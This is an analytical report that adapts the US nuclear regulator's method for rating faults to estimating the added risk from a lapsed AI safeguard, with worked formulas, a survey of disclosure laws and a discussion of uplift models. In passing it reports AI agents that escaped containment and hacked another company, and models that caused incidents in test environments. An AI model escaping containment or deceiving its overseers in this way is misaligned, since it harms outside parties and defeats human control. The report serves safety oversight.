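# Estimating the added risk from a weakened AI safeguard

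## What counts as a safety finding, in a reactor and in an AI company

An AI safeguard is a measure that stops or limits harm from an AI system. Some safeguards block requests for help with a bioweapon, and others monitor what AI agents do inside a company's own network. Developers sometimes leave a safeguard off, set it up wrongly, or learn late that it works less well than they thought. Usually nothing visible follows, so it is hard to judge how much the lapse mattered.

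Nuclear regulators in the United States have for decades assessed faults that caused no harm. If a backup pump is broken for two months and the plant never needs it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects commercial reactors, still rates the fault, often by estimating how much it raised the chance of a serious accident. The incremental risk of a weakened AI safeguard is a similar measure of how much risk the weakness added while it lasted, compared with the risk if every safeguard had worked as intended.

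### Core damage and how engineers estimate it

The core of a reactor holds uranium fuel sealed in long metal tubes, with water flowing past to carry off the heat. The fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so the water has to keep flowing. If it stops for long enough, the tubes overheat and break, and the fuel may melt. Engineers call this core damage. It happened at Three Mile Island in 1979 and in three reactors at Fukushima in 2011. Core damage doesn't necessarily hurt anyone outside the plant, because a containment building surrounds the reactor, and at Three Mile Island the containment largely held. But most accidents that release a lot of radioactivity would damage the core first, so regulators use core damage as a measure of risk.

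Core damage frequency (CDF) is the expected number of core-damage accidents per reactor per year. A CDF of 1 in 100,000 means that 100,000 such reactors, each running for a year, would have about one accident on average. Such accidents are too rare to measure their frequency by watching a single plant, and all the world's commercial reactors together have run for only about 20,000 reactor-years. Engineers therefore have to calculate the frequency by combining estimates for the events that lead to core damage.

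The model is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which starts from an event that could set off an accident and works through everything that would then have to go wrong. In an invented example, a plant loses grid power once in 20 years, its backup generators all fail to start one time in 1,000, and the operators then fail to restore power in time one time in ten. Multiplying these rates gives one core-damage accident in 200,000 years by that route, and a full assessment adds up thousands of routes. The failure rates come largely from the nuclear industry's extensive maintenance and operating records. The multiplication needs care because one flood can disable every generator at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and a model that treats the generators as independent will miss it.

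### The failure and the fault it causes

The NRC uses the word "finding" for only some of the problems its inspectors identify. Staff first look for a "performance deficiency", which is broadly a plant operator's failure to meet a requirement or its own standard when it could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the problem. Under the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026), the inspection manual chapter in force since May 2026, a deficiency becomes a finding only if staff judge it more than minor. They then rate its significance by colour, from green for very low to red for high.

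The same chapter separates the operator's failure from the physical fault it caused. In the NRC's example, a safety pump does not work because the operator failed to write an adequate maintenance procedure. The broken pump is the degraded condition, and the failure to write an adequate procedure is the deficient performance. The finding is about the procedure, while the estimate of added risk is based on the broken pump.

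Under this process, the NRC rates how well the operator runs the plant, using risk to measure how much a failure mattered. A finding can rate badly even if no accident happens. If a pump breaks and the operator did nothing wrong, the NRC does not rate the fault, however dangerous it was. It deals with such faults by other means, such as changing its rules.

The distinction carries over to AI fairly well. Suppose an engineer sets up a new route into a model and forgets to connect the filter that blocks dangerous requests, and nobody checks. The missing check is the deficient performance, and the unfiltered route is the degraded safeguard. From here on, a finding means a documented failure by an operator or developer to do what safety required, which an overseer then rates for importance. Now suppose an outsider gets past the filter with a new trick that no reasonable testing would have caught.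 The filter may be just as weak, but it is doubtful that the developer failed at anything. These cases will be harder to tell apart in AI than in a power plant, because the AI field has not settled what reasonable testing is.

### The main kinds of AI safeguard

Developers stack several safeguards on one another, and each deals with a different route to harm.

| Safeguard | How it works | What it should stop |
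|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests | People who simply ask for harmful help |
| Blocking classifier | A separate model reads requests and answers and cuts off dangerous ones | People who talk the main model out of refusing (a "jailbreak") |
| Account bans | Staff look for misuse across many conversations and close the accounts | Persistent attackers who split a project into innocent-looking pieces |
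| Monitoring and containment of agents | Software or staff review what agents do, and the agents run in closed-off environments | A model that breaks into other systems or hides what it has done |
| Protection of model weights | Encryption, access controls and logging guard the files that make up the model | Thieves, who could run a stolen copy without the developer's filters or bans |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, pairs its classifiers with exemptions for trusted users. Whether a disabled classifier counts as a lapse therefore depends on whether Anthropic meant to disable it. If a classifier is off for a vetted biologist, the safeguard is working as intended if Anthropic chose to exempt the biologist and degraded if the classifier is off by mistake, even though the biologist would notice no difference.

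Account bans depend on staff actively looking for misuse. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) covers operations that its staff disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from cyberattacks to biological misuse. Monitoring of agents inside the company is less complete. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic wrote after its models had caused incidents in outside test environments, describes extending monitoring to "most other forms" of internal use of frontier agents, but not all. To protect model weights, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes encryption and a rule that several people must approve access. OpenAI also runs its models in closed environments and restricts outward connections by default.

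### Who finds out about a lapse

A power reactor has government inspectors, but when an AI safeguard fails quietly, the developer is usually the first to know and often the only one, so outsiders depend heavily on what it has promised to disclose. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover noteworthy cases in which safety practice departed from what the previous report described, "including temporarily", and what they implied for the overall level of risk. The NRC does something similar with a finding, but here the developer rates itself. The commitment has led to at least one important disclosure. As The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's August 2026 Risk Report revealed that its bioweapon classifiers had not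 run on one class of traffic for eleven months. OpenAI has an internal plan under which staff decide how severe an incident is and whether any law requires the company to report it, but its framework contains no commitment to publish the severity grades.

Outside reviewers see only what a developer shows them, though that can be a lot. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, received unpublished material from Anthropic to review the argument in its February 2026 Risk Report that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public text as a result.

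A second METR review had tighter limits. In summer 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in an internal test had escaped containment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated under terms that limited them to 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities weeks before that period began. They also agreed not to examine how well the relevant safeguards had worked. In nuclear terms, the investigators could document the event but not the deficient performance behind it, so they had no finding to rate.

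In a letter, Rep. Casar's office asked Anthropic again whether anyone had seen anomalous activity in its test environments before 23 July 2026, because the company's first reply had not addressed the question. An estimate of incremental risk needs that kind of date because it depends on how long the weakness lasted.

#### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law as enacted, sets out the reporting duty. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Four things count as critical safety incidents:

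- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them without authorisation, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where catastrophic means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

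Three of the four require that harm has already happened, and the fourth requires a deceptive model. A classifier that was switched off for a year, with no known victim, fits none of them. According to Mission Local, a state official testified at a hearing on 10 August 2026 that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" either.

SB 53 can also cover lapses that hurt nobody, because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer that omits a safeguard promised in its framework may be breaking the law. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a private watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a model without the safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk (Fortune, 2026). The duty to comply with the framework resembles the nuclear rule, under which breaking a self-imposed standard can be a performance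 deficiency. The weakness of SB 53's duty is that the developer writes the standard. A California State Assembly analysis noted that the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose and requires only that they explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. They can file these summaries and their incident reports confidentially through a portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, where the public can also report incidents. The state's first anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed is due on 1 January 2027.

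New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws that also deal with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. It too defines a serious incident by the harm that results, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. There may be a second trigger in the EU, because OpenAI undertakes to update the safety report on a model it offers there if it has reason to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". Discovering that a safeguard had been off for months could plausibly count, though OpenAI does not give that example.

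California may go further. In November 2026 the state published recommendations, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), to widen incident reporting, set baseline standards for all AI companies and make independent oversight mandatory. The governor had already signed two bills that prepare for these changes, SB 813 on organisations that independently verify AI systems and AB 1405 on a state registry of AI auditors.

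SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but gives it no scale for grading them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists the triage of incident information among the design choices California makes in implementing the law. A grading scale would also need agreed methods of evaluation. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of a proposed federal framework, argues that these are lacking for loss of control and even for cyber and biological capability.

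### Total risk, added risk and incremental risk

An overseer that wanted to put a number on a lapse would first have to specify which number it meant, because people use "the risk" of an AI model to mean at least three different things. A house with a wood stove and a smoke alarm can illustrate the difference, using invented figures.

The house has a serious fire three times in 1,000 years with the stove and once without it. One fire in 100 kills someone when the alarm works, and three in 100 do when it doesn't. With the stove in and the alarm working, the total risk of a fatal fire is therefore 3 in 100,000 per year, and the stove accounts for 2 of those 3. Suppose the owner takes the battery out of the alarm and forgets about it for a month. The missing battery would add 6 in 100,000 over a full year, so one month adds a twelfth of that, or 1 in 200,000. This is the incremental risk of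 the lapse, whether or not the house catches fire that month.

For an AI model, the total risk is what remains with all the safeguards in place. Anthropic calls this "remaining absolute risk" and assesses it for each type of threat. The stove corresponds to the risk added by releasing the model, often called uplift, which is how much more likely a catastrophe is because people can use the model. Any figure for uplift depends on what the model is compared with, and companies choose different comparisons. OpenAI, in one of its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, compares the help a model gives a novice with the help available from 2021 tools, whereas Anthropic's "marginal risk" compares the risk from its own models with the risk that other AI systems pose anyway. The battery corresponds to a safeguard that worked badly for a time. Here the model is in use in both cases, and the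 only difference is whether the safeguard worked.

The three can change independently. A dangerous model may have a trivial lapse, such as a filter that fails for ten minutes on a route nobody uses. Another model's total risk may be low almost entirely because of one safeguard, so losing that safeguard for a month could matter a great deal. The ratings developers now publish mostly concern the total. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's August report raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Readers couldn't tell from that change how much any single lapse had contributed, or whether a lapse that Anthropic had since repaired still counted.

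## How the nuclear regulator calculates the added risk

In its Significance Determination Process, the NRC calculates the added risk by running a plant's risk model twice, once for the plant in its normal state and once with the fault included. It takes the difference and scales it by how long the fault lasted. Most findings don't need this calculation. An inspector first answers a list of screening questions, and if these show that the finding clearly matters very little, it gets the lowest rating and the operator only has to fix the problem. Findings that may be more serious go to specialist risk analysts. Experienced inspectors who want to become analysts need 18 to 24 months of further training before they can start running the models on their own, according to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Significance Determination Process* (2021).

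### Putting the fault into the model

The analyst starts with the deficiency that inspectors found and works out which equipment it affected. The plant's risk model includes a probability that this equipment will fail when needed, and the analyst changes that probability to reflect the deficiency.

Under the NRC's handbook for its analysts, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), the analyst treats a component's failure as certain if the component could not have worked without repair or replacement. If it was only less reliable than usual, the analyst raises its failure probability. Sometimes it makes more sense to change what the model counts as success. For example, if a plant normally needs only one of its three pumps and one pump has lost some of its flow, the analyst may assume that the plant now needs two.

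Some breaches of the rules don't change the model. In one of the handbook's examples, a backup diesel generator is required to start and take up its electrical load within 10 seconds, but takes 20. The operator may have to report this and repair the generator, but the analyst does not count it as failed if 20 seconds is quick enough for the accidents in the model.

### The formula and the colour bands

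Running the changed model gives the core damage frequency while the fault is present. A fault usually lasts for only part of a year, so the NRC takes an average over the whole year, weighted by time:

new annual CDF = (CDF with the fault × fraction of the year with the fault) + (baseline CDF × rest of the year)

The 2021 technical basis has a slip here, with both frequencies multiplied by the fraction of the year with the fault. The formula is correct in an earlier edition, the NRC's *Significance Determination Process Basis Document* (2006). Subtracting the baseline CDF from the new annual figure leaves the added risk, which engineers write as ΔCDF, the change in core damage frequency:

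ΔCDF = (CDF with the fault − baseline CDF) × fraction of the year with the fault

The baseline is the plant's ordinary risk, which accounts for random failures that happen even at well-run plants and the average time equipment spends out of service for maintenance.

The size of ΔCDF determines the colour. These are the bands in the manual chapter that took effect in May 2026:

| Colour | Added core damage frequency, per year | How the NRC describes the finding |
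|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 10⁻⁶ (1 in a million) | Very low significance |
| White | Above 10⁻⁶, up to 10⁻⁵ | Low significance; performance is acceptable but risk is outside the normal range |
| Yellow | Above 10⁻⁵, up to 10⁻⁴ | Moderate significance; performance is still acceptable but the safety margin is significantly smaller |
| Red | Above 10⁻⁴ (1 in 10,000) | High significance; the loss of safety margin may be unacceptable |

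A parallel set of limits, each ten times lower, applies to accidents that would release a lot of radioactivity early. In 2026 the NRC changed how staff separate minor problems from Green findings, but not how they evaluate anything more serious.

The NRC expresses the added risk from a one-off fault as an annual rate because it based its limits on guidelines for permanent changes to a plant, which raise the risk year after year. To use the same scale for temporary faults, the NRC assumed that a fault is a sign of an underlying problem, and that similar faults would keep occurring just as often if nobody corrected that problem. A Yellow finding therefore means roughly that the plant's added risk would stay in the Yellow range if the operator left the problem uncorrected.

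### A diesel generator out of action for 60 days

Suppose that a plant has a baseline CDF of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year, and that this rises to 8 × 10⁻⁵ when one of its backup diesel generators can't start. These figures are invented. While the generator is broken, the frequency is higher by 6 × 10⁻⁵ per year. If the fault lasts 60 days, the added risk is:

6 × 10⁻⁵ × 60/365 = 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ per year

That is just inside the White band. One more day would raise the result to 1.003 × 10⁻⁵ and make the finding Yellow. The same fault at this plant would be Green if the operator fixed it within six days. It would not normally be Red, because the NRC usually counts at most a year of exposure, and a full year would add only 6 × 10⁻⁵.

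In the example, the plant's risk was four times its normal level during the 60 days, but only about one and a half times normal over the whole year. These two figures are easy to confuse. Both are correct, so someone could quote the first to alarm the public or the second to reassure it.

#### Annual frequency and incremental probability

The added risk can also be expressed as a probability. The incremental core damage probability is the extra chance of an accident during the period of the fault itself. The NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessment and Risk Management Significance Determination Process* (2024), which covers operators who misjudge the risk of maintenance work, has the formula:

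incremental core damage probability = increase in CDF × hours the condition lasted / 8,760

A year has 8,760 hours and 60 days is 1,440 hours, so the generator fault again comes to 9.9 × 10⁻⁶. This time the result is a probability for the whole 60 days, in which the fault added about 1 chance in 100,000 of core damage. The ΔCDF of 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ per year is the same risk spread over a year.

On a graph of the plant's CDF against time, the fault appears as a block 6 × 10⁻⁵ high and 60 days wide. The incremental probability is the block's area, and ΔCDF is the height the block would have if its area were spread over the full year. Results from the maintenance process aren't fully interchangeable with the others, because the NRC measures those increases from a slightly lower baseline, that of a plant with no equipment out for maintenance.

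### Why the rest of the plant matters

The same broken generator can be Green at one plant and White at another. To see why, let q be the probability that the generator fails when needed, and let R be the plant's core damage frequency. The model can calculate R on the assumption that the generator certainly fails, written R(failed), or that it certainly works, written R(working). The actual frequency is a weighted average of the two:

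R = q·R(failed) + (1 − q)·R(working)

Multiplying out and collecting the terms that contain q gives:

R = R(working) + q·[R(failed) − R(working)]

If q changes and everything else stays the same, then:

change in R = change in q × [R(failed) − R(working)]

The term in square brackets depends on how often the grid fails, whether the other generators start, and how quickly operators can restore power, but not on how reliable the generator itself is. Reliability engineers call this term the generator's Birnbaum importance.

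Suppose the generator in the example normally fails 2 times in 100, so q is 0.02. R(working) is then about 1.88 × 10⁻⁵ and the bracket is about 6.12 × 10⁻⁵. A complete breakdown raises q to 1, an increase of 0.98, and multiplying that increase by the bracket gives the 6 × 10⁻⁵ used above. The equation also works for partial faults. If the generator had instead become less reliable, failing 22 times in 100, q would have risen by 0.2. Over 60 days that would have added about 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is still White but a fifth of the risk added by a complete breakdown.

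At a second plant with an extra source of backup power, the bracket is ten times smaller. A generator that is completely broken for 60 days adds a risk of just under 10⁻⁶ there, so the finding is Green. Both operators made the same mistake for the same length of time, but the added risk was greater at the first plant because it had less backup power.

The NRC used similar algebra in 2006 to show why multiplying by time is correct. The model multiplies probabilities along each route to core damage, so a generator that is out for 60 days of the year affects the result as much as one with a 60/365 chance of being out at any given moment.

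Inspectors once had a table that did much of this for them. In the NRC's *Significance Determination of Reactor Inspection Findings for At-Power Situations* (2000), they looked up how often the triggering event was likely to happen, how long the fault had lasted, and what equipment was left. A "train" is a set of equipment that can do a whole safety job by itself. For a loss of grid power, which the NRC's generic example put at once in 10 to 100 years, the table worked out as follows:

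| Backup still available | Fault lasted over 30 days | 3 to 30 days | Under 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trains of different kinds | White | Green | Green |
| One system of several similar trains | Yellow | White | Green |
| One train | Red | Yellow | White |
| None | Red | Red | Red |

The NRC assumed that a single train would be unavailable 1 time in 100, and that two trains of different kinds would both be unavailable 1 time in 10,000, which is 1 in 100 multiplied by itself. But it assumed that a system of similar trains would be unavailable 1 time in 1,000, however many trains it had, because whatever disables one of them may disable the rest (common-cause failure).

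### What one failure says about its twin

The equation for the change in R assumes that only the broken component has changed. That assumption is often unsafe, because the failure is also evidence about similar components nearby.

The NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* gives a real example of this problem, an inspection finding about a diesel generator that failed to start in its monthly test because paint had jammed two rods in its fuel controls. Workers had painted the generator right after its previous successful test, and nobody had checked that it still worked. The other generator had not been painted recently. The NRC does not name the plant or give the finding's colour. If paint disabled a generator for 30 days at the invented plant above, the added risk would be 4.9 × 10⁻⁶, a White finding.

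The NRC defines the deficiency broadly, as a failure to check that equipment works after maintenance. It therefore does not treat the paint problem as a one-off, although an operator could reasonably do so because the second generator had no paint on it. The same rule covered both generators. With a different work schedule, the painters might have reached both before the next test, or another unchecked job might have disabled the second one in a different way.

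To put a number on this, NRC analysts use records of past failures. Let Q be the total probability that a generator fails. Of all the failure events in a pair of generators, let α₁ be the share that affects only one and α₂ the share that affects both. The probability that both fail is then:

P(both fail) = (α₁Q)² + α₂Q

The first term covers two separate failures that happen to coincide, and the second covers a shared cause. Once one generator has failed because of a deficiency, the estimated probability that the other fails too becomes:

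P(other fails, given that one has) = α₁Q + α₂

If Q is again 0.02, the second generator had a 1 in 50 chance of failing when needed before the fault. If 3% of failure events affect both generators, the estimate after the fault is 0.97 × 0.02 + 0.03, which is about 0.049, or 1 in 20. The second generator has not physically changed, but the analyst has more reason to doubt it and has to include this doubt when calculating the CDF with the fault, which is 8 × 10⁻⁵ in the example. The NRC reports that this adjustment is often a large part of a finding's total.

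Operators have therefore worked hard to prove that particular failures were isolated, often by testing the twin generator and showing that it works. The NRC gives them no credit for a passed test, partly because a successful test doesn't guarantee that the generator would keep running through a real accident. It also argues that if analysts gave credit for everything that worked, every event short of core damage would score zero.

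The second argument is a good reason not to treat the twin as perfect, but a weaker reason to ignore the test altogether, since a generator that has just run properly is surely somewhat more likely to work than one nobody has tried. The NRC accepts that its method can overestimate or underestimate the risk, because the shares come from past failures with many different causes rather than from one specific cause, such as poor checks after maintenance. The models also leave out causes shared by different systems. If the same careless maintenance crew worked on the generators and the cooling pumps, the estimate would probably be too low.

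### Accidents that could have happened

As the NRC explained in 2000, the process estimates the added risk from all the triggering events that could have occurred while the fault existed. The rating does not depend on whether the grid stayed up for the whole month that the painted generator was out of action, though it may well have. A lapse can therefore be rated Red even if it harmed nobody.

The NRC describes its general approach as remembering failures but treating successes as a matter of chance. The analyst enters a pump that broke as broken, but gives a pump that ran perfectly throughout at least its usual probability of failing, because it might have failed on another day.

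The process also leaves out some kinds of bad luck. Suppose the plant's other generator was down for scheduled maintenance during one week of the fault. The plant was in much more danger that week, but the analyst uses the average maintenance time instead of counting the actual overlap. The NRC wants to rate the operator's mistake, which was the same whether or not it overlapped with properly planned work.

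This becomes harder to defend when two mistakes overlap. If they have separate causes, the NRC rates each as though the other had not happened, although it does rate the effects together when a single mistake disables two pieces of equipment. The NRC acknowledged in 2006 that the combined risk during an overlap could be greater than the two risks added together. It relies on considering all of a plant's findings together later, when it decides how closely to supervise the operator. That may well produce a sensible response, but neither mistake's colour rating shows how dangerous the overlap was.

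The calculation changes if the operator's mistake sets off an event, such as a loss of grid power. The analyst then treats that event as certain and removes the other triggering events from the model. The model gives the probability that core damage would have followed, and the analyst subtracts the baseline probability to get the added risk.

### False precision

The main objection to this calculation is that its results look far more exact than they are. In the generator example, one extra day turned a White finding into a Yellow one, but nobody knows the CDF with a failed generator precisely enough for a day to matter. If the correct figure were 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 8 × 10⁻⁵, the 61-day fault would be White.

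The NRC acknowledged in 2006 that no risk model, however detailed, would produce "any absolute “true” risk value". Engineers can check a model of water flow against an experiment, but they have no comparable way to check a calculated core damage frequency. Human error is especially hard to model, and the NRC noted in 2000 that experts had no consensus on how to estimate it.

Some of the numbers are conventions rather than measurements. When an operator underestimates the risk of maintenance work but has taken one or two kinds of precaution, the NRC reduces the calculated risk by half an order of magnitude, or roughly a factor of three. For three or more kinds, it reduces the risk by a factor of ten. The NRC chose this quick, consistent rule because the benefit of many precautions is generally impossible to quantify.

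The NRC replies that its decisions are "risk-informed" and not "risk-based", meaning that the calculated risk is only one of the inputs to the decision. A panel of managers reviews any finding that looks worse than Green and considers qualitative evidence as well as the calculation. The operator can respond in writing or at a public meeting before the rating becomes final, and can appeal afterwards. If the available models don't suit a finding, the NRC can rate it on qualitative criteria instead. The colour bands are also deliberately wide. Each covers a factor of ten, so an error of 20 or 30 per cent usually doesn't change the colour, though it can when a finding falls close to a boundary.

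How much freedom the managers have is less clear. The NRC says that, on a strict definition, its approach "might be considered" risk-based. It designed the process to make ratings less subjective, which limits how far managers can depart from the result. Managers who depart from the guidance have to justify it, and they can't use the exception to create a new colour threshold. The NRC also relies on openness to expose weak assumptions. But it has restricted public access to the models of individual plants since the attacks of September 2001, so outsiders who read the reasoning behind a rating often can't rerun the calculation.

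A better defence is that the decision doesn't need a very precise number. The NRC uses the rating mainly to decide how much extra inspection a plant should get, and by then the operator has usually fixed the fault. The NRC therefore accepts more uncertainty here than when licensing a change that could affect a plant for the rest of its life. If it gets a colour wrong, the likely result is too much or too little inspection. For the generator that was out for 61 days, the managers could not change the 10⁻⁵ threshold, but they could ask the analyst how certain the estimate of 8 × 10⁻⁵ was.

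## The same calculation for an AI safeguard

The risk added by a broken generator depends on how often the grid fails, how much more likely core damage becomes when it does, and how long the generator is out of action. An AI safeguard has equivalents for all of these, but the formula needs two more terms. The NRC's main calculation counts every core-damage accident equally, whereas misuse of an AI system could mean a stolen password or an epidemic, so the size of the harm has to go in. And a weakened safeguard may affect only some of a model's users, while a broken generator affects the whole plant. Together these give:

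incremental risk = attempt rate × (success probability with the safeguard degraded − success probability with it intact) × harm per success × exposure time × share of attempts reached

An overseer would work this out separately for each route to harm, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, and add up the results.

| AI term | Nuclear counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate | Frequency of triggering events, such as losses of grid power | Someone decides to make an attempt |
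| Rise in success probability | Rise in the chance that a triggering event ends in core damage | Attackers can look for a way round |
| Harm per success | None in the main calculation | Harm varies enormously between routes |
| Exposure time | Exposure time | None; both include the time taken for repairs |
| Share of attempts reached | None, since the fault affects the whole plant | The weakness may exist in only one product or for one group of users |

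*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses similar terms to estimate the total risk from AI. It multiplies the frequency of triggering events, the probability that the whole chain of events follows, and the resulting harm. For misuse, it splits the frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes per year, because AI can draw in new attackers and also let existing ones attack more often. The same split is useful for a lapse, because a filter that fails unnoticed probably attracts no new attackers but may let someone who has already found the gap try many more times.

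"Success" here means that the harm happens. Someone planning a biological attack has to get instructions, obtain materials, produce the agent and release it. Most chatbot safeguards mainly affect the first of these steps. If most attackers would fail at a later step anyway, a lapse that doubles the chance of getting a dangerous answer could raise the chance of a successful attack by a much smaller factor.

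### A worked example

Suppose that people make 10 serious attempts a year to carry out a certain kind of attack with a model's help. With the safeguard intact 0.1% of attempts succeed, and with it degraded 0.5% do. The safeguard is degraded for 30 days, and the weakness reaches 20% of attempts. All these figures are invented. The number of extra successes to expect is:

10 × (0.005 − 0.001) × 30/365 × 0.2 = 6.6 × 10⁻⁴

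That is about 1 chance in 1,500 of an attack that the intact safeguard would have prevented. If a successful attack kills 1,000 people on average, the lapse added about 0.66 expected deaths. Nearly all such lapses would cause no deaths, but about 1 in 1,500 would lead to an attack that kills an average of 1,000 people.

As with the generator, there are very different ways to describe this lapse. The attempts it affected were five times as likely to succeed as normal. But even with perfect maintenance, the expected number of successes by the model's users that year would have been 0.01, and the lapse raised it to 0.01066, an increase of less than 7%.

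Adding up the routes to harm requires a common unit. Suppose there were also 200 attempts a year at a lesser crime, and the same fault raised the chance of success from 5% to 6% for 20% of attempts over the same 30 days. This would add 0.033 expected successes, 50 times as many as on the first route. If each did a thousandth as much harm, the second route would add only a twentieth as much risk as the first. An overseer who counted successes without weighting them by harm would wrongly conclude that most of the added risk came from the lesser crime.

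### From evasion time to the chance of success

The two success probabilities in the example have to be estimated, and *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate such numbers from tests. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and this one is for a hypothetical developer whose AI model would be dangerous without safeguards. It includes an "uplift model", which estimates how much risk the AI model adds with its safeguards in place, compared with a world in which nobody has the AI model.

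The attackers in the uplift model are novices, people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The developer needs three kinds of input:

- Experts on the threat estimate the number of attempts per year, the damage from a success, how long novices are willing to keep trying, and how their chance of success grows with time if they have no AI.
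- Tests of the model's capabilities help the experts estimate how the chance of success grows for a novice who has the model without any safeguards, and how many hazardous requests that novice makes per day.
- A red team, whose members try to defeat the safeguards on the developer's behalf, shows how much time people need to get around them for a given number of requests.

The central idea is the time-cost curve, which plots a novice's chance of success against the time spent. For any such curve p(t), the yearly risk is:

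risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

In this equation, a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage per success, and f(t) describes how the time novices spend varies between attempts. The integral is the average chance of success over all attempts. The developer calculates the risk once with the curve for novices without AI and once with the curve for novices who have the protected model, and the difference is the uplift. The paper's equation for the no-AI case appears to use the curve for the unprotected model by mistake, but its definitions in words are clear.

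The curve for the protected model comes from shifting the curve for the unprotected one:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

In this equation, r is the number of requests the novice has had answered, Q is the number made per day, and E(r) is the total time spent getting around the safeguards for those requests. The novice gets the same answers and the same chance of success, but later. Safeguards reduce the risk in this model because some people give up before then.

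A simplified calculation with invented numbers can give the probabilities in the worked example. Suppose a novice has no chance of success before getting 100 answers and a 1% chance afterwards. At five answers a day, this takes 20 days with an unprotected model. If getting around the intact safeguards takes another 40 days, the novice needs 60 days. If only one novice in ten would keep going that long, the average chance of success is 0.1%. If the safeguards weaken and getting around them takes only 10 days, the total falls to 30 days. If half of all novices would keep going that long, the average chance rises to 0.5%. Real curves would be smooth, and the time needed would vary between people.

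#### The six assumptions

The model depends on six assumptions:

- Novices can succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on the attempt.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they start at times spread evenly over the year.
- Each attempt is independent of the others.
- The AI affects the risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
- Novices ask the protected model for the same things, in the same order, as they would ask an unprotected one, and simply spend longer getting the answers.
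- Novices want a fixed number of answers per day and gain little from any more.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any errors overstate the risk. They also call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but think it is generally better than having no model.

Some of the assumptions are harder to accept for a lapse than for ordinary use. The sixth assumption is reasonable if the safeguards are always the same, since a novice working in a laboratory can use only so much advice in a day. But someone who noticed that a filter was off might collect months' worth of answers in an afternoon, in case it came back on. The first assumption is a problem because an attempt that takes 60 days can't fit inside a 30-day lapse, so the novice would do part of the work with the safeguards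 intact. Clymer and colleagues explore this situation in a separate simulation of safeguards that suddenly fail.

Conservative estimates can understate the risk added by a lapse. In a safety case, it is prudent to assume that attackers get past the safeguards more easily than they probably do. But if a developer applies that caution to the intact safeguard, the lapse looks smaller, so a figure copied from a safety case could easily err in the developer's favour. In the worked example, a cautious estimate of 0.3% for the intact safeguard, with the degraded figure still at 0.5%, would halve the estimated incremental risk. An overseer rating a lapse would want either the best available estimates of both probabilities or caution that lowered the intact estimate and raised the degraded one.

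### The risk without AI cancels

The uplift model requires an estimate of how often people would succeed with no AI at all, and the calculation for a lapse does not. Let R stand for the risk in each case. The uplift with the safeguard degraded is R(degraded) − R(no AI), and with it intact it is R(intact) − R(no AI). Subtracting one from the other gives:

[R(degraded) − R(no AI)] − [R(intact) − R(no AI)] = R(degraded) − R(intact)

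In the worked example, some of the 0.1% of attempts that succeed with the safeguard intact might have succeeded without AI too. If half of them would have, the uplift is 0.05 percentage points with the safeguard intact and 0.45 with it degraded. If none would have, the figures are 0.1 and 0.5. Either way, degrading the safeguard adds 0.4 percentage points. Likewise, in the nuclear calculation, accidents in which the broken generator makes no difference are equally frequent in both runs of the plant's model, so they cancel out.

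This removes one awkward argument from the assessment, because it doesn't matter which comparison a company prefers when it measures uplift.

The attempt rate and the harm stay in. If both are the same with the safeguard degraded as with it intact, then over a full year, with the weakness reaching every attempt:

R(degraded) − R(intact) = a × D × (average success when degraded − average success when intact)

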